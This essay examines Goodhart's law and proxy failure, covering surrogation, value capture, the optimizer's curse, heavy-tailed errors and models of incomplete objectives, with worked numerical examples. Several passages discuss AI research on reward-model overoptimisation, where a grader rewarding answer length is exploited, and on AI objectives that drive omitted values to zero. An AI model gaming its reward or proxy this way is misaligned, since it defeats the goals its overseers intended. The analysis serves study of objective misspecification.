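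Some of the extra weight might be reasonable if participants also disliked emissions for other reasons, such as damage to forests. Even so, the experiment identifies an error that listing more objectives would not catch. Participants had the right objective, and lower emissions did serve it, but they misjudged how much money a given reduction in emissions was worth.

### Forgetting that the proxy is a proxy

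Accounting researchers call it surrogation when managers act as though a measure were the strategy it represents. A company whose strategy is to please its customers might track the average score from a customer survey. A manager who surrogates will take a higher score to mean that customers are happier, even if the score rose because staff stopped sending the survey to people who had complained.

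A manager who chases the score for a bonus, while knowing that it isn't the same as happy customers, is gaming the measure. Gaming can look identical to surrogation, in which the manager mistakes the score for the goal, but the two call for different responses. Changing the bonus may stop the gaming, but a manager who surrogates sees nothing to correct.

Choi, Hecht and Tayler, who gave surrogation its name, ran two experiments on how pay affects it (*Lost in Translation*, 2012). They drew on the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Shane Frederick's theory that people faced with a hard question answer an easier one without noticing. For example, a manager might answer "Did the number go up?" instead of "Did we carry out the strategy?" As they predicted, surrogation was more common when pay depended on a single measure of a strategic aim than when it depended on several. When there are several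 measures and they sometimes disagree, it is presumably harder to mistake any one of them for the strategy. Using several measures should help less if they all leave out the same thing.

However, managers can surrogate even when their pay does not depend on the measure. In the experiment reported in *Surrogation*, the mere presence of a measure was enough. This is the best evidence that surrogation is more than gaming, since the managers had no bonus to gain. It also means a company cannot rule out surrogation by keeping its measures out of the pay formula.

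*Strategy Selection, Surrogation, and Strategic Performance Measurement Systems*, a follow-up by the same three researchers, found that taking part in choosing the strategy reduced surrogation. To their surprise, deliberating about the strategy did not. If these results hold outside the laboratory, a firm that consults its managers at length but then chooses the strategy and its measures for them may do little to prevent surrogation.

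That result fits poorly with the idea that people surrogate because they do not think hard enough, but a brain-imaging experiment by Black, Kirwan and colleagues supports it. The difference in brain activity between thinking about measures and thinking about strategic objectives resembled the difference between concrete and abstract words, and people who showed more activity and took longer to respond surrogated less. But this is a correlation. People who already understood the difference between the measure and the objective may have taken longer because they had more to consider, so making everyone else slow down might not help them. Tayler co-wrote the imaging study and the two studies on pay and strategy choice, so this evidence is less independent than the number of experiments suggests.

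### Value capture

The philosopher C. Thi Nguyen describes a deeper change in *Value Capture* (2024). A person whose values are rich and subtle, or becoming so, enters a setting, such as a school, a profession or an app, that offers a simplified version of those values, usually as a number. The simplified version then takes over the person's reasoning about what to do. For example, someone buys a fitness tracker to become healthier and ends up caring about the step count, or a student goes to university out of curiosity and comes to care about grades.

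Nguyen gives two main reasons why people adopt the simple version. The first is that it is clear. It is hard to tell whether one is becoming wiser, but easy to tell whether one's grade average is rising, and knowing exactly how one is doing is pleasant, as it is in a game. The second, which Nguyen takes from the historian Theodore Porter, is that numbers are portable. A teacher's written comments on an essay are hard to interpret without knowing the pupil and the course, but a distant admissions office can understand a grade because it leaves out everything that depends on that knowledge. Large institutions rely on portable information, so they tend to adopt the values that it can express and pass them on to their members.

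Surrogation is a confusion about what a measure represents, and the manager who notices it still wants the customers to be happy. Captured people, however, have come to want the number itself. That makes it hard to check a figure of merit by asking people what they care about, since those who are captured will name the figure. But Nguyen's case rests on examples and philosophical argument, and it is often hard to tell capture from an ordinary change of mind. For example, a runner who began for her health and now loves racing against the clock may have found something she values on full reflection.

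Simple public measures also have advantages. Staff at different depots can all work to a 48-hour delivery standard without consulting each other, but they might interpret "serve the customer well" differently. Simple rules also make favouritism easier to catch. A manager who promotes people on a subtle judgement of their merits can promote friends without anyone being able to prove it. If the firm publishes a points system, a rejected candidate can add up the points. Nguyen accepts that public measures can expose bias and corruption, but argues in *Transparency Is Surveillance* (2021) that they also push experts to act only on reasons that outsiders can understand.

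The argument from coordination is weaker than it looks. Steve Luczo, the head of Seagate Software, wrote that setting out the company's objectives had shown its managers their common purpose and helped to integrate the organisation, and the document that did this listed 39 objectives with no overall score. But such a list cannot rank two plans that serve different objectives, so at some point the firm still needs a simpler rule. The argument from favouritism is stronger, although whoever designs the points system can favour friends by choosing what earns points.

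Both arguments support using a simple measure to make decisions, but neither requires anyone to value the measure for its own sake. A promotions panel can apply the points system strictly and still think it a crude guide to merit. The surrogation experiments suggest that this attitude is hard to maintain, since the mere presence of a measure can lead people to start substituting it for the strategy in their minds.

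## Why does optimising harder make an error in the figure worse?

A planner who never forgets that the figure is only a proxy can still be misled by it, because a search for high scores is also a search for errors that raise the score. Manheim and Garrabrant separate four ways in which this happens:

- The top scores contain more than their share of lucky errors (they call this "regressional").
- The search reaches extreme plans, where the old relationship between score and goal no longer holds ("extremal").
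- The planner's own action breaks the causal link that made the measure informative ("causal").
- Other people manipulate the measure for their own ends ("adversarial").

The remedies differ, and a planner who applies the wrong one may gain nothing from it.

### Selecting lucky errors

Suppose a city has to choose one of 100 sites for a clinic and ranks them by a consultant's estimate of how much good a clinic would do at each. Each site's score is U = V + error, where V is the site's true value. Assume that V and the error are independent, meaning neither gives any information about the other, and that both follow a normal distribution (the bell curve) with a mean of zero, so a site of value zero is average.

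A high score can come from a good site or a lucky error, and usually owes something to both. With normal distributions, the expected true value rises in a straight line with the score. The slope of the line is the covariance of V and U (how far they vary together) divided by the variance of U (how widely the scores spread). Because the error is independent of V, the covariance is simply var(V), and the variance of U is var(V) + var(error). So the average true value of sites with score U is

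E[V | U] = U × var(V) / (var(V) + var(error))

If V and the error both have variance 1, half of any score comes from V, on average. We can see this without the formula because V and the error have the same distribution, so their expected contributions are equal.

The largest of 100 draws from a normal distribution with variance 1 averages 2.51, so that is the best true value the city can expect to find among its sites. The scores have variance 2, which spreads them more widely by a factor of 1.41, and the top score averages 3.55. The site that earned it is worth half of that on average, or 1.77. The same calculation for shorter and longer lists of sites gives these results:

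| Sites compared | Expected top score | Its expected true value | Best true value available |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 |
| 1,000 | 4.58 | 2.29 | 3.24 |

As the city surveys more sites, it overestimates the one it chooses by more, and that site falls further short of the best on the list. But the chosen site still keeps getting better, so lucky errors don't justify stopping at ten sites, though the cost of surveying the rest might.

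*Some Comments on "Goodhart Taxonomy"* objects that this does not feel like what Goodhart's law was about.

The objection is fair. The line that links score to true value is the same for 1,000 sites as for ten, so no regularity has collapsed. Manheim and Garrabrant still treat this mechanism as the most fundamental of the four, because it affects every inexact measure.

### The optimizer's curse

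In 2006 the decision analysts James Smith and Robert Winkler coined the term "optimizer's curse" for the gap between the winning estimate and the result. Even if every estimate is unbiased, a planner who picks the option with the highest one should expect to be disappointed. In their simplest example, three options are all worth exactly zero, and the estimates have a standard deviation of 1. The highest estimate averages 0.85, so the planner overestimates the chosen option's value by 0.85 on average.

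The disappointment is smaller when one option really is much better, because luck then has less influence on the choice. *Correction to: "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) gives it as 0.54 when the true values are 1 apart and 0.07 when they are 3 apart. The original paper gave 0.22 and zero because of a simulation error.

*The optimizer's curse* (2026), a blog post by a statistician, stresses that the curse affects the estimate and that the decision may still be good. The estimate matters when somebody bases a budget on it. A firm that picks the best-looking option at each of 50 depots and adds up the 50 winning estimates will overstate the total. The errors do not cancel, because picking the best-looking option favours overestimates at every depot.

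The correction is to shrink each estimate towards the average for plans of its kind. In the clinic example, the city halves every score, and the top one falls from 3.55 to 1.77, which is what the site will deliver on average. Halving every score doesn't change their order, so the city builds on the same site but expects less from it.

Shrinking can change the choice when some scores are more reliable than others. Suppose that the true values still have a variance of 1. One site scores 2.0 in a full survey whose error has a variance of 0.25, and another scores 3.0 in a quick desk estimate whose error has a variance of 3. The formula multiplies the first score by 1/1.25 and the second by 1/4, which gives 1.6 and 0.75 and puts the surveyed site ahead. Reversals like this are likely when a planner compares familiar options with speculative ones. The order can also change if the sites belong to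 groups with different averages, for instance if earlier clinics in shopping centres did better than those in business parks.

*Embedded Agency* calls this the easiest of the four problems to beat ("just use Bayes"), while Manheim and Garrabrant write that it cannot be avoided. Both are right, because shrinking the estimates solves only part of the problem. It removes the disappointment if the city can estimate the variances, perhaps from how earlier clinics turned out. But when all the estimates are equally noisy, no calculation can identify the sites that were merely lucky, so the city has to measure better to get closer to the best site.

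### Why the tails of the error matter

In the clinic example, half of even a very high score is real because the true value and the error have the same distribution. When the two distributions have different shapes, the real share of a very high score depends on their tails, meaning how quickly extreme values become rare. Normal distributions have light tails, which make a huge error so improbable that a very high score most likely comes from a good site with a fairly lucky error. If the error is heavy-tailed, large errors become rare more slowly than any exponential curve falls, and a very high score most likely comes from an ordinary site with an enormous error.

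As a simplified example, suppose one estimate in a thousand counts a neighbouring city's patients by mistake. A planner comparing ten sites will probably never encounter this error, but among 10,000 sites about ten will have inflated estimates, and these will top the list whatever their merits.

In *Catastrophic Goodhart*, Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved results about a planner who accepts only plans that score above some threshold and keeps raising it. They assumed that the error is independent of the true value. If large errors become rare faster than any exponential curve, and true value has no upper limit, the expected true value of the accepted plans rises without limit. If the error is heavy-tailed and the tail of the true value is sufficiently lighter, the expected true value approaches the average for all plans, which is what the planner would get by picking at random.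 That is a loss for a planner who put a lot of resources into the search or already had a better-than-average plan.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* examines what happens before selection reaches the limit, also with an independent error. In two of its cases, true value is spread evenly between 0 and 1. When the error has an exponential tail, the true value of the selected plans rises as selection gets stricter, then levels off. When the error follows a power law, which has a much heavier tail, true value rises and then drops sharply. The drop occurs because a poor plan needs a bigger error than a good one to clear the selection threshold, and the bigger a power-law error has to be, the further past the threshold it tends to land. Among the plans that clear the threshold, the poor ones therefore tend to score higher.

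El-Mhamdi and Hoang draw a rule of thumb from the power-law case. If ρ is the correlation between score and true value, selecting a smaller share of the plans than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. With a correlation of 0.9, that threshold is about half the plans. Selecting the top 1 per cent safely would take a correlation of 0.99995, which hardly any real measure could reach.

The rule is much too strict for other kinds of error. When the error is normal, the same paper finds that the correlation fades extremely slowly. In one example, true value and error both have power-law tails, with the error's tail heavier, and the harm appears only when the planner selects about one plan in four million. If true value has the heavier tail, the score becomes more reliable among the highest-scoring plans. For example, a publisher takes little risk in picking the book with the highest forecast if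 its best-sellers outsell other books by far more than any forecasting error.

An error that is independent of a plan's true value also does limited damage. A better plan needs less help from the error to clear a threshold than a worse one, so it is at least as likely to clear it. On average, selecting by the score can therefore be worse than picking at random only if the error depends on the true value.

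*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* drops the assumption of independence. For normal distributions in which the error and the true value have covariance c, the slope becomes

(var(V) + c) / (var(V) + var(error) + 2c)

With c = 0, this is the clinic formula. Majka and El-Mhamdi show that if true value varies more than the error, harder selection keeps raising true value. If the error varies more, the slope can be negative. For example, if true value has a variance of 1, the error has a variance of 4, and their covariance is −1.5, true value falls by a quarter of a point on average for each extra point of score. But the slope is the same for ordinary plans as for extreme ones, so the planner would already be able to see from past records that high-scoring plans do badly.

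Errors are harder to catch when they occur only at the extremes. Majka and El-Mhamdi construct an example in which the worst plans are the most likely to have huge errors in their favour, and true value falls to its minimum as the threshold rises. In that example, a lighter tail makes true value fall faster, so heavier tails are not always worse.

Even light-tailed errors that average zero at every level of true value can spoil the selection. Kwa and colleagues describe a score that is exact for very good and very bad plans but noisy for middling ones, whose true values lie between −1 and 1. The highest scores nearly all belong to middling plans, so as selection gets harder, the expected true value approaches only 1. (They give the limit as 0, but it works out at 1, because the better middling plans need a slightly smaller error to reach the same score.) They think real errors often violate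 independence, at least in the software they study, so the proofs are more useful for identifying possible failures than for predicting actual ones.

### Plans beyond the record

Searching more widely can also increase the error when chance plays no part. Suppose that x hours of weekly overtime per worker add 10x − x² parts to a factory's output, because tired people work badly. The factory has never tried more than one hour, which added nine parts, and its planner assumes ten parts an hour. Over the range the factory has tried, this rule is never off by more than one part. If the planner can schedule up to ten hours, ten hours has the highest forecast, at 100 extra parts, but the factory gets none. The best choice was five hours, which would have added 25. Halving the forecasts would not have helped, because ten hours would still have had the highest one.

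Manheim and Garrabrant distinguish this kind of oversimplified model from a change of regime, where the relationship itself changes past some point. Their example is a wind gauge that reads too low in winds beyond its range. A company that puts turbines wherever the readings are highest may pick sites where the real wind is strong enough to wreck the turbines. Careful analysis of the factory's old data might have revealed a slight curve, but collecting more readings in moderate winds would not show where the gauge begins to fail.

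### Breaking the link by acting on it

If the gauges are accurate but the company fills one windy valley with turbines, the turbines slow the wind and the power output falls short of the forecast. Manheim and Garrabrant use windmills to show that a planner can understand an existing relationship perfectly and still destroy it by acting.

More often, the measure and the goal have a common cause, and someone raises the measure without changing that cause. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), a study of language models, gives the example of answers that are long because they are informative. If a grading program learns to reward length, selecting the answers it scores highest produces longer answers that are no better. In the most direct example in Manheim and Garrabrant, a teacher simply changes the grades.

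They also describe a milder case, in which a teacher trains pupils in general test technique. Scores on two different tests will then agree less, because the pupils no longer differ much in a skill that affected both. The pupils may be no worse off, but further selection on either score now achieves less. A planner cannot tell from past records whether a link will survive interference, but can find out by trying the change in a few places first.

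### Gaming by other people

In the spring of 1902, French officials in Hanoi feared plague and paid rat catchers for every dead rat. The catchers delivered more and more, with no visible effect on the rats underground. When the heaps of corpses became a nuisance, the officials instead offered everyone in the city one cent per tail. Soon people noticed live rats without tails, which catchers had perhaps spared so that they could breed. Some residents set up rat farms. When the officials ended the scheme, the farmers released their now worthless rats, and the city's rat population surged.

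*Dead rats, dopamine, performance metrics, and peacock tails* (John, Caldwell and colleagues, 2024) uses the Hanoi rat case, taken from the historian Michael Vann, to introduce a general account of proxy failure. In this account, a proxy comes under pressure when somebody rewards or selects on the basis of it and there are ways to raise it that do not serve the goal. Those ways are often easier, as cutting off a rat's tail is easier than killing it and leaves it able to breed. Higher stakes increase the pressure. The pressure need not end in failure, however, because some proxies are too closely tied to the goal for anyone to fake, and sometimes a failing scheme collapses, as Hanoi's did.

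John and colleagues argue that this can happen without anyone intending it. They apply the same account to peacocks' tails, which peahens use to judge a mate, and to addictive drugs, which act directly on a chemical signal the brain uses to value things. They argue that gaming by people works in the same way as the causal failures above, except in how the proxy is raised.

In a published commentary, Jonathan Bartlett objects to treating two different kinds of selection as one. Natural selection can favour only what is already useful, whereas a person can choose a step because of where it will lead. This is a strong objection for planning. A rat farm costs money for cages and feed before it yields any tails, so a process that rewarded only today's tails would have eliminated it, but the residents could foresee the bounty. A planner who tests a measure by trying random variations on existing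 plans will therefore miss schemes that a person with something to gain would think of. The claim that rewarding a proxy puts pressure on it still holds, because that pressure does not require foresight.

### Is it ever right to maximise a figure known to be wrong?

Stuart Armstrong's *All I know is Goodhart* shows that a planner who knows the figure is wrong, but not in which direction, has no reason to stop short of maximising it. A plan's true value is its score plus an unknown correction. If, for every pattern of corrections the planner considers possible, the exact opposite pattern is equally likely, then the average correction for every plan is zero. Each plan's expected true value therefore equals its score, and the best choice is the plan with the highest score.

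The clinic example is consistent with this advice. The city knows that the top score is probably too high, but if all the estimates are equally reliable, the top site is still its best choice.

Armstrong resolves this by arguing that planners rarely have symmetric beliefs. He imagines a nail factory that wants nails but scores itself by the number of straight pieces of metal it makes. The correction that must be added to this score to get the true goal is the number of nails minus the number of pieces. The opposite correction would make the true goal twice the number of pieces minus the number of nails, which is an implausible goal for a nail factory.

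He also adds the belief that the proxy's best plan is worse, by the true goal, than some default plan. In the delivery example, the monthly bulk shipment scored 95 and the present rail contract 50. Suppose the planner trusts the score for rail but believes the bulk shipment is worse by the true goal. The correction to the bulk shipment's score must then be below −45, so the corrections no longer average zero, and maximising the score is a mistake.

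One reader replied that this belief rules out very little. The planner would drop the monthly shipment and find a very different plan whose score is also misleadingly high, such as delivering only to customers near the plant. Distrusting the monthly shipment gives the planner no reason to distrust that plan. To rule it out, the planner must know something about how the errors of very different plans are connected, or must believe that every plan scoring above some level is worse than the default. The reader suspected that the second belief might just be a complicated way of telling the planner to accept any plan that is good enough. Armstrong writes that the further belief is not enough to identify the true goal, which takes other information.

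On his argument, a planner who wants to hold back needs some reason to think that the highest scores are wrong in a particular direction. One such reason is that the figure leaves out things people value, and plans can raise their scores by using up the resources those things need.

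## When does an incomplete objective leave us worse off than doing nothing?

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2020) model this problem mathematically in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*. They had in mind a designer who gives a robot its goal, but the model fits any planner who maximises a figure that leaves something out. In the philosophy paper *Against Proxy Optimization*, Neth (2026) uses the model to ask when maximising a proxy does harm, and applies the answer to measures as different as school test scores and GDP.

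### Why everything left out falls to its floor

In the model, a state of the world is a list of numbers, one for each feature that matters, such as the amount of happiness or beauty. Every feature has a floor, the lowest value it can take. Raising any feature uses resources, and the total used can't exceed a fixed limit. True utility measures how well a state serves the true goal, and it rises with every feature. The proxy rises with every feature it includes, but it leaves out at least one.

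Under these assumptions, maximising the proxy pushes every unmentioned feature down to its floor. The proof is by contradiction and starts by assuming that the state with the highest proxy score still has an unmentioned feature above its floor.

1. Lower that feature slightly. The proxy score stays the same, because the proxy leaves the feature out.
2. The new state costs less, because cost rises with every feature, so part of the budget is now free.
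3. Spend some of it on a feature that the proxy includes. Costs change smoothly, so there is always an increase small enough to afford.
4. The proxy score is now higher than it was at the start, so the first state did not have the highest score after all.

The proof does not depend on the value of the feature the proxy omits. A planner who fully optimises the proxy will give up a vital feature as readily as a trivial one for any gain in the score.

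The same can happen when the features in the proxy have no value of their own. Suppose a clinic cares about how many patients recover but scores itself on the number of appointments, because the two have been correlated in the past. If appointments and recovery compete for staff time, maximising appointments reduces recovery to its lowest possible level. Neth suggests this helps explain why correlations disappear under optimisation pressure.

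Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate the model with a website that recommends posts. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. True utility is the sum of the four, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. In the simulation, true utility rose at first, levelled off and then fell, and every other two-feature proxy also ended in a loss of true utility. If no feature can go below zero, the best state has all four at 5, totalling 20. Maximising the proxy puts revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at zero, totalling 14.1.

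### Happiness without beauty

Neth works with a smaller example. Let x be happiness and y beauty, with neither able to fall below 0. True utility is x + y, and the budget is

2^x + 2^y ≤ 20

Each further unit of a feature doubles how much of the budget that feature uses, so splitting the budget evenly gives the highest true utility. Then x = y, 2^x = 10, and x is about 3.32, which gives a true utility of about 6.64.

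Now suppose that nobody can measure beauty, so the planner maximises x alone. Beauty falls to 0, which still uses 1 of the budget because 2^0 = 1. That leaves 19 for happiness, so x and true utility are both about 4.25. The planner has lost about 1.75 if they started at (3, 3), where true utility was 6, but gained about 0.25 if they started at (2, 2), where it was 4.

The model does not fix the route from start to finish. Suppose the planner at (3, 3) first spends the unused budget on happiness and cuts beauty only when the budget runs out:

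| Happiness | Beauty | True utility |
|---|---|---|
| 3.00 | 3 | 6.00 |
| 3.58 | 3 | 6.58 |
| 4.00 | 2 | 6.00 |
| 4.17 | 1 | 5.17 |
| 4.25 | 0 | 4.25 |

While some of the budget is unused, each gain in the proxy is an equal gain in true utility. After that, happiness rises only as beauty falls, and the rate of loss starts at 1.5 units of beauty per unit of happiness and ends near 19. In the last step in the table, beauty falls by one unit while happiness rises by 0.08 of a unit.

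### The original condition and two objections to it

The main theorem in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell is about how bad the result can get. It uses a condition that Neth calls Compactness, which concerns the set of states that reach a given level of true utility within the budget, whether or not they respect the floors. This set must be closed and bounded for every level, however low. Loosely, a planner who moves far enough in any direction must either break the budget or fall below the chosen level.

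The theorem is that Compactness holds if and only if maximising any incomplete proxy can push true utility down to any level, provided an unmentioned feature has a low enough floor. The happiness example satisfies the condition. If beauty could fall to −10 instead of 0, the planner would end at about (4.32, −10), with a true utility of −5.68. With a floor of −100, true utility would be about −95.7.

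Neth's first objection concerns the proviso about floors. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* claims in its introduction that optimising any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves people arbitrarily worse off, whatever state they start from. But Compactness does not guarantee a fall below the starting point. It holds with a floor of 0, yet the planner who starts at (2, 2) ends up better off.

The second objection is that Compactness excludes any true utility with a lower limit. Neth replaces x + y with

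1 / (1 + e^−(x + y))

which ranks all states in the same order but squeezes their values between 0 and 1. Compactness now fails, because every state within the budget has a utility above 0, and without the floors those states stretch away without end. Yet a planner who starts at (3, 3) and maximises happiness still ends in a worse state than before.

This second objection leaves the theorem intact, since losses can be arbitrarily large only if utility has no lower limit. But a planner deciding whether to use a proxy needs to know if the proxy's top plan beats the alternatives. That depends only on the order of the states, while compactness also depends on the numbers attached to them.

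### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth proposes two conditions that avoid both problems.

- **Minimal Balance**: in every feasible state where true utility is highest, at least one unmentioned feature is above its floor.
- **Actual Balance**: in the status quo, some unmentioned feature is above its floor, and every feasible state with that feature at its floor is worse than the status quo.

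Under Minimal Balance, the proxy is not valid for choosing, because its top state has every unmentioned feature at its minimum and so cannot be one of the truly best states. The proxy might still be valid for improving, as it is when starting from (2, 2).

If Actual Balance holds, the proxy's top state is worse than the status quo, so the proxy is not valid for improving. Because the status quo is always available in this model, a proxy that is not valid for improving is not valid for choosing or ranking either. The condition holds from (3, 3), since no state without beauty is worth more than 4.25, but it fails from (2, 2), since 4.25 is more than that state's value of 4.

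Two measures of proxy loss quantify these failures. Ideal proxy loss is the highest possible true utility minus the true utility of the state that scores highest on the proxy. Actual proxy loss is the true utility of the status quo minus the true utility of that same state, so a negative value is a gain over the status quo.

| | Start at (3, 3) | Start at (2, 2) |
|---|---|---|
| True utility of the status quo | 6.00 | 4.00 |
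| True utility of the proxy's top state | 4.25 | 4.25 |
| Ideal proxy loss | 2.40 | 2.40 |
| Actual proxy loss | 1.75 | −0.25 |
| Valid for choosing? | No | No |
| Valid for improving? | No | Yes |

Neth uses ideal proxy loss to decide how much to give up to find and maximise the true goal. In the example, this beats maximising the proxy if the planner gives up less than 2.40. That limit is right for the planner at (2, 2), but the planner at (3, 3) can also do nothing and keep 6. Maximising the true goal would raise this to only 6.64, so finding it is worth at most 0.64 to that planner.

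In support of Minimal Balance, Neth asks us to imagine the features as parties bargaining over the budget. The proxy is then a deal made while some parties are absent, and a good deal would not leave all the absent parties with nothing. This comparison assumes much of what it should show, because in John Nash's standard theory of bargaining the solution maximises the product of the parties' gains, so every party that could gain gets something, whereas a true goal that adds features together can leave one with nothing if that feature uses a lot of the budget or adds little value.

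### How long is the long run?

Both conditions describe where the planner ends up, but not how long it takes to get there. On the route from (3, 3), a planner who stopped anywhere before (4, 2) would have gained. Neth quotes Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, but adds that it would be foolish to count on dying before the proxy fails. Without further assumptions about the route, a planner cannot use the model to predict when, or whether, gains will turn into losses.

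Limited resources can also keep a planner from driving everything the objective omits to zero. A parks department rewarded for the number of trees it plants may ruin a few flower beds, but it controls too little of the town's budget to do that much damage. The result applies most strongly to planners who control a large share of the resources and search hard for ways to reallocate them.

### Do the features have to compete?

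The second step of the proof assumes that cutting an unmentioned feature always frees something the planner can use. *Power and Limitations of Aggregation in Compound AI Systems* (2026) explains that economists who study incentives call two tasks substitutes if effort on one raises the marginal cost of effort on the other, and complements if it lowers that cost.

A feature that the proxy leaves out can survive optimisation if it complements one that the proxy includes. Suppose a factory maximises output, x, and ignores the upkeep of its machines, y. With an invented budget of x² + y² − xy ≤ 12, the highest possible output is 4, which requires upkeep of 2. Cutting upkeep to zero would reduce output to 3.46, because neglected machines break down. The planner therefore maintains the machines without valuing upkeep. But if the link is so weak that cutting upkeep frees some of the budget on balance,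 the proof still applies and upkeep falls to its floor.

*Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) studies how an employee divides effort among competing tasks. Its leading example is a proposal to pay teachers according to their pupils' test scores. Critics feared that teachers would give up encouraging curiosity and creative thinking to drill the skills on the test. In a model where the burden on the employee depends only on total effort, Holmstrom and Milgrom show that the best contract can be a fixed wage that ignores the scores. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) draws the same lesson for software objectives, that it may be right to leave out an easily measured outcome if the other important ones cannot be included.

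Holmstrom and Milgrom also found a way to avoid this problem. If one teacher can teach basic skills and another can teach creative thinking, paying the first by test scores no longer draws effort away from creative thinking. An organisation can therefore sometimes make an incomplete measure safer by changing who does what, without improving the measure.

### Uncertainty and other people

The basic model does not include chance. Neth suggests adding it by treating each feature as an expected value, which is the average over possible futures weighted by their probabilities. The proof then works as before, with expected beauty falling to its minimum.

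A true utility that depends only on expected values leaves out whether risks occur together. Suppose each of a city's two reservoirs has an even chance of running dry in a given summer. The city has no water in half of all summers if both always run dry together, but it never runs out if one is always full when the other is empty. The expected amount of water in each reservoir is the same in both cases, so the utility is the same too, even though planners who want a robust plan care a great deal about the difference.

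In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026) model a designer who must fix a proxy objective before anyone knows which outcomes will be attainable. The proxy therefore has to be right about a great many outcomes that may never come up. Their baseline is the best average result available to an agent that knows nothing about the world or the designer's wishes, and they treat it as the value of the situation before the agent arrives. They prove that an agent capable enough to maximise the proxy fully will do worse than this baseline unless the proxy contains a vast amount of information about the true goal.

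The same paper proves a more hopeful result, which it calls Goldilocks' Law. However little information a proxy may carry, some proxy and some level of optimisation pressure together beat the baseline on average, as long as the baseline policies are not all equally good in practice. The proof does not show how to find the right level, and the gain could be tiny.

The pessimistic theorem makes the strong assumption that the values of different outcomes are independent. In real preferences, these values are related. For example, a firm that learns how much its customers dislike a two-week wait can infer something about how much they dislike a three-week wait. Marklund and colleagues extend the theorem to groups of similar outcomes that share the same value, but the values of different groups must still be independent.

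Neth's version of the model also leaves out other people. Customers who dislike late deliveries may leave, and the lost sales may force the firm to change course long before service reaches its lowest level. Neth accepts that a planner's lack of control might prevent proxy failure, but doubts that outside events will always help. They can just as easily make a proxy that used to work stop working.

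### Is the status quo balanced?

Actual Balance is a claim about the world as it is. Neth supports it with G. K. Chesterton's advice not to remove a fence until you know why somebody put it there. The current state of things may be far from ideal, but there is often a reason for it.

Shah, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2019), in *Preferences Implicit in the State of the World*, make a similar argument about robots. People arrange the places they live in to suit themselves, but forget to mention the preferences that are already satisfied. In simple simulated environments, the researchers' software used the starting state to infer which side effects to avoid. This argument supports a presumption in favour of preserving whatever people have had the power and time to arrange. It gives much less reason to preserve the state of a polluted river or a disease that nobody has tried to treat, since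 nobody arranged those to suit the people who suffer from them. If the proxy measures the neglected thing, maximising it may do a lot of good before it does any harm.

The condition is also harder to meet when many things matter. Extend the happiness example to 20 features, each starting at 3, with a budget of 200 so that the budget per feature is unchanged. The status quo is worth 60. The proxy is the sum of whichever features it includes:

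| Features left out of the proxy | True utility of the proxy's top state |
|---|---|
| None | 66.4 |
| 1 | 64.4 |
| 3 | 60.1 |
| 4 | 57.8 |
| 10 | 42.5 |

A proxy that leaves out three of the 20 features still does slightly better than the status quo, but one that leaves out four does worse. The Actual Balance condition fails in every row, because the planner could give up any single feature and still reach 64.4 by spreading the budget over the rest. Actual Balance is therefore sufficient for harm but not necessary, so a planner cannot conclude that a proxy is safe because the condition fails.

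These numbers depend on the assumption that more of one feature can always make up for less of another. If one of the four missing features is drinkable water, the planner can't compensate for its loss by improving the other 19. Actual Balance then holds however long the list is, and leaving out that one feature is enough to make the proxy harmful.

### When is an incomplete proxy harmless?

An incomplete proxy does no harm if the planner cannot change the features the proxy omits. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that a suitable proxy then rises and falls with true utility. In the happiness example, a planner who starts at (3, 3) and must keep beauty at 3 ends with a true utility of 6.58, close to the maximum of 6.64. However, it is difficult to hold a feature constant when nobody can measure it.

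Sometimes a feature the objective omits is worth less than what the planner would have to give up to keep it. Neth gives a case where the budget is x + y ≤ 5, true utility is x + 2y and the proxy is y. If neither feature can fall below 0, both the proxy and true utility are highest at (0, 5), so the planner is right to give up all of x.

Optimising an incomplete proxy can also be safe if the steps are small. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define a feature's sensitivity as the true utility it adds per unit of budget. If the proxy includes the most sensitive features and the planner wastes nothing, small increases in the proxy also increase true utility, because any budget taken from an unmentioned feature adds more utility where it is moved. This is guaranteed only near the starting point, because as the favoured features grow, they may need more budget per unit or become less valuable, until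 the unmentioned features are the more sensitive ones. This is one reason for revising a proxy or stopping early.

### Neth's dilemma

In decision theory, people should maximise a utility function, but Neth argues that they have no good one to use. A broad function, which depends on everything that matters, is too complicated to write down, while a narrow one, such as one based only on money, is easy to write down but subject to proxy failure.

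Some decision theorists would answer that nobody has to write down a utility function. If a person's preferences satisfy certain axioms, such as preferring a to c whenever they prefer a to b and b to c, they already act as if they were maximising some utility function. Neth replies that the axioms give very little guidance. For example, someone who cares only about the number of appointments at a clinic can satisfy all of them.

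According to Neth, the dilemma also applies to cost-benefit analysis, which adds up a project's gains and losses in money, and to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do as much good as possible with the resources it has. He regards the metrics they both rely on as proxies, and argues that making decisions by maximising these proxies will often be self-defeating in the long run.

The best reply is that an objective can fall between broad and narrow, since an analyst who cannot value beauty precisely can still give it a rough weight. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) shows that giving something a rough weight does not guarantee that the chosen plan will preserve it. In the paper's example, a restaurant manager uses a proxy that rises with both the number of meals served and customers' satisfaction, but trades one against the other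 so badly that the top-scoring plan sacrifices satisfaction completely. The paper proves that such proxies exist but does not show that they are likely.

The happiness example shows roughly how wrong a weight must be before planning with it is worse than doing nothing. A planner who counts beauty at a twentieth of its true worth ends at (4.25, 0), the same point as if the proxy had omitted beauty. At half its true worth, the planner ends at about (3.74, 2.74), with a true utility of 6.47. For someone who starts at (3, 3), the break-even weight is a quarter of the true worth. So planning with a weight that is wrong by a factor of three still beats doing nothing, and a feature that nobody can value accurately is usually worth including at a guess. This helps only with features that somebody has thought of and can estimate at least roughly.

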